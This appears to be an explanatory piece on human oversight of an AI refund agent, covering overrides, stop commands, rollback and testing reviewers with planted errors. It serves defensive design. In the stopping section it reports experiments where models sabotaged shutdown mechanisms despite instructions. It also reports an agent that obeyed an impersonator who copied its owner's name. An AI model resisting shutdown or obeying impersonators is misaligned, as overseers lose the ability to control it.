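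Like a shelved alarm, an override should normally expire automatically. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off an automatic brake because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then sometimes forget to switch it back on. Other people may also need to know about an override. If a homeowner cancels a burglar alarm, for example, the security company has to be able to check that it was her. Herrmann notes that no empirical studies have yet derived requirements for such interfaces, so a list of fields like this one rests mostly on reasoning and examples.

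### How much effort an override should take

Approving the agent's proposal takes one click. If an override takes two minutes of typing, a reviewer with a growing queue has a reason to approve a refund he doubts. Those two minutes cost the shop $1.33, much less than the $60 overpayment, but the reviewer sees only the queue. If the form is too easy, he can turn away an honest customer on a hunch without having to explain it.

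Hospitals have tried different amounts of friction. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software sorted its warnings to doctors into three levels. The mandatory level stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged, the warning level 54.2% and the reminder level about 1%. The levels also covered different kinds of problem, so friction probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

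Stopping a prescription is not always right, though. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial of an alert that made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake.

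Some of the friction in overriding a system comes from outside the form. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if she followed it. Herrmann similarly expects many employees to reject a system's output only if their organisation supports them in doing so.

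The shop can require more effort for overrides that could do more harm. Lowering a refund to the price paid needs only a reason and a click, because the payment record supports it. Refusing a refund should also need a note, and paying more than the price should need the supervisor's approval. The software could also require a reason for one approval in 20, chosen at random, so that approving is not always quicker than overriding.

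### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The review is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, but older reviews found similar rates.

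Many of these overrides are correct, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about or that don't apply to the patient. The share of inappropriate overrides in O'Sullivan's review ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found a similarly wide range. Experts judging the same overrides mostly agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences between alerts, hospitals and criteria.

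In two outpatient studies, the share of overrides judged appropriate differed widely by kind of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who most often overrode alerts about drug combinations, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and researchers judged only 29.4% of the overrides they checked appropriate. A hospital that knew only its override rate could not tell whether most of its overrides were appropriate.

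The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts don't help much. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by adjusting the dose (27.1%). Both are promises, and the form cannot show whether the doctor kept them. The hospital could check by looking for a later blood test or a changed dose.

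Pharmacists revealed even less about their reasons in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*. In three months, 73 of them overrode 93,010 alerts. The software offered four reasons, and they chose "Clinician Reviewed" 89.4% of the time. They added a written explanation to only 1.2% of the overridden alerts about drug combinations. One prescription review produced 89 overridden alerts, and a pharmacist is unlikely to explain that many carefully.

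Removing poor alerts seems more promising than demanding better reasons for overriding them. The pharmacy study recommends dropping low-value alerts, such as those about food, which made up 28.9% of the overrides. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that hospitals also commonly filter alerts by severity or by the patient's laboratory results.

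An override that lasts for a set period would also spare doctors repeated alerts, provided it ends early if the dose or the patient's condition changes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a previous record of such a drug, but only about 4% for the others. Some of the overrides in the first group were probably for patients who had already tolerated the drug.

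Changing how alerts behave has had less clear results. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, compared several common redesigns, including forms that require a reason for an override. Only tailoring alerts to pharmacists' and prescribers' different roles appeared to make prescribers accept more of them. Requiring a reason may still create a useful record, but there is little sign that it makes people reconsider.

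An alert can be useful even if doctors override it four times out of five, because it may prevent a serious mistake the fifth time. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, and seven found better outcomes for patients. However, most of the studies were of poor quality, and a smaller share of the randomised trials, eight of 13, found a benefit.

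### Do overrides improve decisions?

Drug alerts are mostly warnings. Where software recommends a decision, researchers can ask whether people do better by departing from it.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall. By law, their aim was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

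A fair comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues solved this in three steps:

1. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges faced similar defendants.
2. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. From their results, the researchers estimated how much misconduct that whole group would have committed.
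3. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Without this step, a lenient judge would look worse merely for releasing more people.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random choices. The better and weaker judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

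Hiring managers did no better overall. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a test scored green, yellow or red. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. They could ignore the score, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired, for example, a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired.

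Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time, in a job where half the workers leave within about three months. The exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either. The data do not show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant said no. But the results were similar when the analysis included only groups with plenty of green applicants.

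The child-welfare study is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk reports uninvestigated. The fault made some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and looked at what workers had done in 11,802 referrals.

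Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those scored too low and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the reports scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as highest-risk and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They turned down the other 43% of mistaken flags even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

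Newer experiments often measure how much an algorithm influences people without settling who was right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether a different score leads to a different decision about the same applicant. It also cites Sele and Chugunova, whose participants were less likely to intervene when an algorithm's recommendation was least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges in one study followed the risk assessments they received 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show who was right in the other 30%.

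### Why the results differ

The hotline workers had information the score lacked. The fault had turned some entries in a family's history into zeros, but workers could still see the correct records and knew what the caller had said. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The report contained facts the algorithm ignored, but most judges used them badly.

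The two tasks also differed in whether people had a record to check. A worker who sees three earlier investigations in the file can tell that a score based on none is wrong, but a judge who disagrees with a forecast has no such record because the event hasn't happened yet. Overrides based on a record deserve more trust, so in the shop, noticing the voucher is a better reason to override than deciding that a customer "seems dishonest".

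It probably also matters whether people learn how their decisions turned out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they learned little from a bad exception. Bail judges can learn the wrong lesson from a striking case. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable gain in safety. None of the three studies varied how much feedback people received, so this explanation is less certain than the one about information.

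### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two of the shop's reviewers, Joel and Marta, each receive 1,000 refunds that the agent wants to pay. The software assigns the refunds at random, and 50 of each reviewer's 1,000 are wrong. Each reviewer refuses 60.

| | Joel | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong refunds refused | 40 | 3 |
| Correct refunds refused | 20 | 57 |
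| Wrong refunds approved | 10 | 47 |
| Losses prevented, at $150 each | $6,000 | $450 |
| Cost of refusing correct refunds, at $20 each | $400 | $1,140 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net effect | $3,600 gained | $2,690 lost |

Marta would have stopped three wrong refunds if she had picked her 60 at random. A manager who looked only at override rates would still see two equally active reviewers.

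An audit of the overrides alone would expose Marta, but it would miss another kind of poor reviewer. Someone who correctly refuses four wrong refunds but approves 46 others has a perfect override record. The shop therefore has to check approved refunds too. It should expect about two wrong refunds in a random sample of 200 that Joel approved, and about ten in a sample of the same size from Marta.

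An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 refunds, a good reviewer will override about one. If it makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer still overrides only one refund, he has caught at most 2% of them and may not be reading the cases. A change in the rate is also hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed.

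Once the shop knows the difference, it could let Joel override alone and have a colleague confirm Marta's refusals. It should also find out what Joel looks at. If he always compares the photograph with the product's serial number, Marta can learn to do the same, and perhaps the agent can too.

### How lenders look for unequal treatment

A set of good overrides can still be unfair, a problem lenders have long had to consider. A loan officer can approve an applicant who scores below the credit-score cutoff (a "low-side" override) or refuse one who scores above it (a "high-side" override). US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, so a lender compares how often officers override in favour of, or against, applicants from different groups who have similar scores.

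Suppose 400 white and 200 Black applicants score just below the cutoff, and officers approve 40 of the white applicants (10%) and eight of the Black applicants (4%). A gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone, but there may be a legitimate reason for it. If most approvals cite proof of extra income, the lender should compare approval rates for white and Black applicants who had such income.

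The override forms could look faultless even if the treatment was unequal. An officer may have asked white applicants whether they had a second job and rejected other applicants without asking. Every approval would then have a good reason and a payslip attached. To detect this, the lender has to read the files of people who didn't get an override and see what help they received. It also has to examine the score, since a biased cutoff can harm people whose scores no officer overrides.

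Research on other public decisions gives mixed results, so each organisation has to check its own records. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from sentencing advice. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

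### Turning overrides into changes

Herrmann uses an office coffee machine to distinguish an override from a change to the system. If one person wants more water, she can turn a knob for that cup. If nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the default. For the shop, a monthly review could work as follows:

1. Group the overrides by reason and type of refund.
2. Check a sample of overrides and approvals against the facts.
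3. Decide whether the cause is missing data, a bad rule, the model or the reviewers.
4. Try the proposed change on last month's cases.
5. Have a named person approve it, and tell the reviewers what has changed.

Suppose 55 of last month's 90 overrides cite "refund above price paid". If the payment service capped refunds at the price paid, all 55 would be unnecessary. The override rate would then fall by more than half even though reviewers were just as attentive, so the shop should record the date of the change next to the figures.

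Override records can also suggest a different threshold for review, but they aren't enough to justify one. If reviewers never override refunds between $200 and $220, those refunds may be safe, or the reviewers may not be reading them. The shop should raise the threshold only if an audit finds few errors in that range.

Training the agent on overrides is riskier, because the model may treat every decision as correct. Joel and Marta refused 120 refunds, including 77 that were fine, and approved 57 that were wrong. A model trained to copy them would receive the right answer for only 43 of the 100 wrong refunds. Some hospital researchers have proposed software that learns which alerts each doctor tends to ignore and hides them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this approach as feasible in single-site studies. Such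 software could learn to hide an important alert if a tired doctor ignored it often enough.

Copying only the best people doesn't fully solve the problem. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. The good judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests they relied on facts it didn't have. In the shop, the "evidence relied on" field could show which facts the agent lacks. If Joel keeps ticking the serial number, giving the agent access to serial numbers may help more than another thousand examples of his refusals.

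The shop should therefore train the agent on refunds whose outcome somebody has checked, including some that reviewers approved. It should keep part of that set out of training to compare the new version with the old one. Otherwise the agent may simply get better at proposing refunds that Joel and Marta accept.

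## Stopping, taking over and undoing

An override changes one decision, but a fault like the duplicate refunds can affect every order the agent handles. The shift supervisor then needs commands that act on the agent itself. Four of them are easy to confuse:

| Command | State of the agent afterwards | Half-finished work | Who may use it in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Still running with its access intact, but starting nothing new | The current step finishes and the rest waits | Any reviewer |
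| Stop | Program ended and access withdrawn | The software records each step as done, not started or unknown | Any employee, though only a supervisor may restart the agent |
| Take over | Idle, or limited to suggestions, while a person does the work | The person receives the open cases and a list of what the agent has already done | Staff who have practised the work |
| Roll back | Unchanged, so somebody should pause or stop it first | Software restores earlier records or makes correcting entries | The supervisor, because a rollback can erase good work |

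Without a pause command, people may not intervene at all. Herrmann notes that an emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to avoid it and let the process run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graded controls that can slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it or end it completely. A supervisor who is unsure about a strange refund can pause the agent while she checks. If she suspects that an outsider is manipulating it, a pause is not enough, because the agent still has its access.

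Pauses and stops should also end differently. A pause, like an override, can expire by itself, but a stop for a suspected fault should not, because a timer could restart an agent that is still faulty. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), American regulators set no return date when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Each aircraft could fly again only after specified corrections.

### What makes a stop work

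A stop has to work from outside the agent. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models. Some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though they were explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the developer's standing instructions made most models more likely to resist. The tests were artificial, and in a benchmark of more ordinary situations the rate was about 16%. A model can act only through the program around it, so people can still stop the system by closing an account, cutting a connection or revoking the program's credentials (its passwords or digital keys).

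The stop must also reach everything the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says that when someone presses Stop, no new tool should run, no new request should go to the model, open approval requests should close, and any helper agents should stop too. If an approval request stays on the screen, a reviewer who clicks "Pay $180" a minute later may still trigger the payment.

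Joshi's own program failed part of this test. In all three attempts, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command and the program immediately reported that it had "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made its change. A "stopped" message is therefore poor evidence that a command has stopped, although one developer's tests of one program can't establish how common the fault is.

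Operators can easily lose track of helper agents. Reid and colleagues describe how helpers can keep working unseen after someone shuts down the supervising agent that launched them. They recommend passing the shutdown command to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case the command never arrives. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also recommends keeping a record of every task that one agent has passed to another.

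In the shop, the stop button should end the agent's program, withdraw its key to the payment service and cancel the payments waiting there. Withdrawing the key alone might not be enough, because the service could still carry out instructions it accepted earlier.

Somebody also has to press the button. Perez recounts how a man's clothing got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. These are only two incidents, but the shop can easily show every new employee where the button is and let them press it in a drill.

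Letting many people stop a system makes misuse more likely, so the software should check who is giving the order. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. Shutting down a refinery unit can itself be dangerous, so California's rules let any employee recommend a shutdown but leave the order to the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

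### When an instant halt makes things worse

Cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and half-reacted material under control. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. In machinery standards, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.

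A stopped system has to stay stopped without relying on equipment that someone has just switched off. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people.

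An abrupt stop can also cause a duplicate payment. Suppose the supervisor kills the agent just after it has sent a customer a $180 refund but before it has recorded the payment. When the agent restarts, it finds an open case with no recorded refund and pays again, creating the kind of duplicate the stop was meant to prevent. A controlled stop would block new payments at once but give the agent ten seconds to record those in progress. Even if the duplicates continued for those ten seconds, at $174 a minute they would cost $29, much less than one typical refund.

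If the program terminates anyway before a step's outcome is known, Joshi recommends marking the step "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A restarted agent should then check with the bank about the $180 before doing anything else with the order.

A controlled stop can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than standing in traffic, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. No single procedure is safe in every situation, so designers have to decide what the system should do when it can't identify the situation.

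### Required stop controls in trading

Financial regulators have turned some of this into law. The SEC penalised Knight Capital under the American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which mainly requires controls that block bad orders before they reach the market. The official text, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), requires the controls to cover orders that appear erroneous as well as those over a credit or capital limit. Surveillance staff must also receive a report immediately after each trade. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker can't loosen them.

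European law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues (Delegated Regulation 2017/589, Article 12). A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm. Compliance staff must either have access to the function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

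A kill function cancels only unfilled orders. It would have ended Knight's trading sooner, but the firm would still have owned the shares it had bought by then.

### Taking over

After the supervisor stops the refund agent, the shop still receives 200 requests an hour. Two reviewers can settle 40, so the backlog grows by 160 an hour. Taking over all of the work would require at least ten reviewers.

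A partial takeover is more realistic. In Herrmann's example, a self-parking car is about to roll over tree roots. The driver can take the wheel, but she can also make the car change direction a little earlier and then let it finish parking. In the shop, people could settle only the orders with an unconfirmed payment while the agent handles the others.

Driving experiments give an idea of how long a person needs to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour. When prompted to resume control in a non-emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres in that time. Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers needed about 35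 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

Driverless taxi companies largely avoid such sudden handovers. When one of Waymo's cars is unsure about something such as a road closure, it can ask a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, reported in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3%, one assistant could serve about 33 cars if they never needed help at the same moment, so Cruise had roughly twice the minimum staff. Remote help suits questions that can wait a few seconds, but it is too slow for emergencies such as a child running into the road.

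### The least practised operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why operators become less prepared to take over as systems do more. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the system and deal with whatever it can't handle. The remaining work is difficult, but the operator gets little practice at it, so she loses skill as well as awareness of the current situation. Bainbridge mentions process operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time for that.

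Monitoring doesn't keep operators ready to take over, because people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". As people hand over more work, they get less practice at the critical thinking they need to judge it. Tired reviewers then approve more, and if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

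Their paper takes a position and reports no experiment of its own. The parts have different support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Experiments, including those on forcing steps |
| Using AI weakens thinking skills | Studies of sustained AI use, plus early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model |
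| Supervising agents makes developers worse supervisors | Mostly developers' own reports and research on their working habits |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to supervise | An argument from related findings about flattery by chatbots |

Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is not a measure of skill. To test whether supervising agents weakens people's judgement, researchers would have to spend months following supervisors and compare their judgement with that of people who still do the work themselves. Bainbridge's argument makes such a decline plausible, but its size is unknown.

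The remedies are sensible even if the decline turns out to be small. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long supervision among several people. At important decisions, the software could display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" They would also keep people who profit from an approval away from the decision. Settling ten refunds a day unaided wouldn't teach the shop's staff to manage a stopped agent and a growing backlog. To practise that, the shop could stop the agent for half an hour on a quiet morning and have the staff run the desk.

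### Starting and ending an intervention

Pauses and partial takeovers are both interventions in Herrmann's sense. Besides being quick to start and end, they should meet four requirements:

1. The person can easily find out beforehand what the effect is likely to be.
2. During the intervention, everyone it affects can see who is in control and when that changes.
3. The person can end it without having to remember the earlier settings.
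4. The person can undo its effects, and the software keeps a record for later review.

Every reviewer's screen should show who is in control. Designers can easily forget this because the person who intervenes already knows. If the supervisor takes over voucher refunds at 14:20 and the screens don't show it, a colleague may assume that the agent is still handling them, and nobody will answer those customers.

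People also need to undo their own mistakes. If the supervisor stopped the agent over a false alarm, the shop needs a safe way to resume, in which the software rechecks each waiting case, drops those that staff have settled by hand and releases the rest gradually. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for resumption procedures in case an interruption proves unwarranted. In trading, the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, mentions automatic controls that promptly reverse temporary changes to credit limits. With these controls, a firm need not rely on somebody to remember the old limit.

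### Three ways to undo

Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy) works well for files, as in the systems by Zhong and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. It works less well for a busy shop, because restoring the 9 a.m. copy at noon would erase three hours of correct work on about 600 requests. It would also erase the record of refunds the bank has already paid, so the agent might pay them again. The shop should correct only the affected orders and check them against the bank's records before restarting the agent.

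Delayed sending holds an action inside the organisation for a while so that it can still be cancelled. Some email programs offer an "undo send" button, which works because the program waits several seconds before sending the message. This is the cleanest way to undo an action that affects outsiders, because nothing has to be recalled.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a second payment that reverses the first. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). Each step of a long task has a matching correction, and if the task fails, the software runs the corrections in reverse order. Suppose the agent issues a new $60 voucher, refunds $180 and emails the customer, all by mistake. The shop would send a second email, ask for the $180 back and cancel the voucher. If the customer has already spent the voucher,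 the shop can't cancel it. The steps that are hardest to reverse should therefore come last, after every check has passed.

Compensating for an action rarely restores the original position. Perez describes an agent that sells a person's investments faster than he can read the confirmations. He can buy them back, but this is slow and costly, and he may not recover everything. Some effects cannot be corrected at all, such as those of the results that OpenAI's agent published and other people then used.

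According to the Singapore Consensus, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is responsible for stopping it and, when necessary, reversing its effects. That may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both, so the shop and its payment provider should agree in advance who cancels what.

### A one-hour hold on refunds

The shop could wait an hour before sending the money for each of the 1,700 refunds that skip review. The bank already allows about an hour for cancellation, so staff would have about two hours to find a mistake. Suppose 17 of these refunds are wrong each day and staff notice two of them in the second hour. Suppose also that an hour's delay costs a customer the equivalent of five cents, and that one customer in 100 writes to ask where the money is, which takes $2 of staff time to answer.

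| Effect of the hold | Dollars per day |
|---|---|
| Two wrong refunds cancelled, at $150 each | +300 |
| Delay for 1,700 customers, at $0.05 each | −85 |
| Replies to 17 customers, at $2 each | −34 |
| Net gain | +181 |

The hold is worthwhile if it prevents at least four wrong refunds every five days. The weakest assumption is the value placed on customers' time. Many customers would hardly notice an hour's delay, because card refunds often take days to appear, but if the delay cost them more than about 16 cents each on average, the hold would do more harm than good.

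A hold that gave the shop an extra hour to cancel payments would be worth much more during a fault. If the duplicate payments continued unnoticed for 90 minutes at $174 a minute, the shop could still cancel all of them with the hold. Without it, the shop could not cancel the first 30 minutes' worth, or $5,220. For longer faults, the hold would save up to $10,440.

All of this depends on checking the refunds while the shop still has the money. The supervisor's exception view finds duplicates in the bank's records, which don't include held payments. Unless the shop adds held payments to the view, she will discover each duplicate an hour later than before, so the hold will gain her no time. The shop could also hold only the risky refunds. If both daily savings came from voucher orders, which make up a tenth of the total, holding just those would reduce the cost from $119 a day to about $12.

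## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The shop's log can show that a named reviewer opened and approved every refund above $200, but not whether he would have noticed a bad one. Marta's log shows as much activity as Joel's, although she picks out bad refunds no better than chance. Asking reviewers how they feel doesn't help much, since the people in Yan's experiment who let most of the excessive actions through felt about as much in control as everyone else. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the shop has to test them on cases whose right answer somebody already knows.

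### Planted errors at airports

Airports have long routinely mixed planted errors, or known bad cases, into real work. A system called threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was false. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how many threats they catch. At many airports, EU rules require that a screener who scores too low retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

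Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the false threats, but screeners can raise such scores by learning to recognise signs that a threat is fake, without getting any better at finding real guns. When 51 of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. They found such problems in 65% of the images where the threat was added to loose items in a tray and 8% of those where it was added to a bag.

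The shop can avoid most of this by reusing refunds it later found to be wrong, changing the names, dates and order numbers but leaving the error as it was. The mix of errors should match what audits have found, for example ignored vouchers, false photographs and earlier credits. A colleague who hasn't seen the cases can then try to tell the planted refunds from real bad ones. If she does much better than chance, reviewers probably can too.

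GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adjusts the difficulty of the image tests it gives screeners. The TSA replaces images that nearly every screener catches and checks whether those that many miss are unrealistically hard. This keeps the test useful but makes scores from different years hard to compare. The shop should keep the difficulty of some planted cases constant so that it can tell a decline in attention from a harder test.

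### Keeping the test from paying out

If a reviewer approves a planted refund, no money should leave the shop. A hidden mark on the case can make the software discard the payment after the decision. The software can lose the mark, so each planted case should also use an order number and a card that the payment service will reject. The shop should try a few planted cases itself before testing reviewers.

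Emails in a test case need the same treatment as payments. A careful reviewer may also phone the customer, so the phone number listed should reach a colleague who knows the case is a test. Afterwards, the software should remove the case from the refund totals, the exception view and any data used to train the agent.

Reviewers should know that the organization plants errors, but not which cases contain them or when they will appear. Reviewers who discover a secret test have good reason to distrust their managers. Telling them about the planted errors may make them more careful, so a one-week test would overstate their usual catch rate. If the organization plants errors continuously, reviewers always work under those conditions, and the measured catch rate is their normal one.

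The programme can stop without anyone noticing. At some American airports, new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so the TSA switched the false threats off for an extended period. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had sent them. GAO recommended that the TSA collect complete results, and later recorded the recommendation as implemented. The shop's exception view could show an entry whenever a week passes without a planted case.

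### How many to plant

Suppose the shop plants two bad refunds a day among the 300 in the queue. Reviewing those two takes six minutes and costs $4 a day. After 20 days, reviewers have caught 30 of the 40, or 75%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 86% (a 95% interval).

That is precise enough for some decisions. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the cost rule justifies the queue at any catch rate above about 32%, and even the bottom of the interval is higher than that. But the estimate isn't precise enough to detect a modest decline in the catch rate. Measuring a catch rate near 75% to within five points either way would take about 290 planted cases, or nearly five months at two a day.

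Results for individuals are even less precise. If one reviewer received 20 of the cases and caught 15, the interval for his catch rate runs from 53% to 89%. The shop should use such a score to decide whom to train, and wait for more data before taking any harsher action. A very poor reviewer can be identified much sooner. Someone who catches 75% of errors will refuse at least five of ten planted cases about 98% of the time, while someone who catches 14% will do so less than 1% of the time.

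### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A reviewer who does well in training, where half the cases are bad, may do much worse at work if bad cases are rare there. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

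Later studies have repeatedly found the effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't remove the effect, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports even in radiologists and airport security officers.

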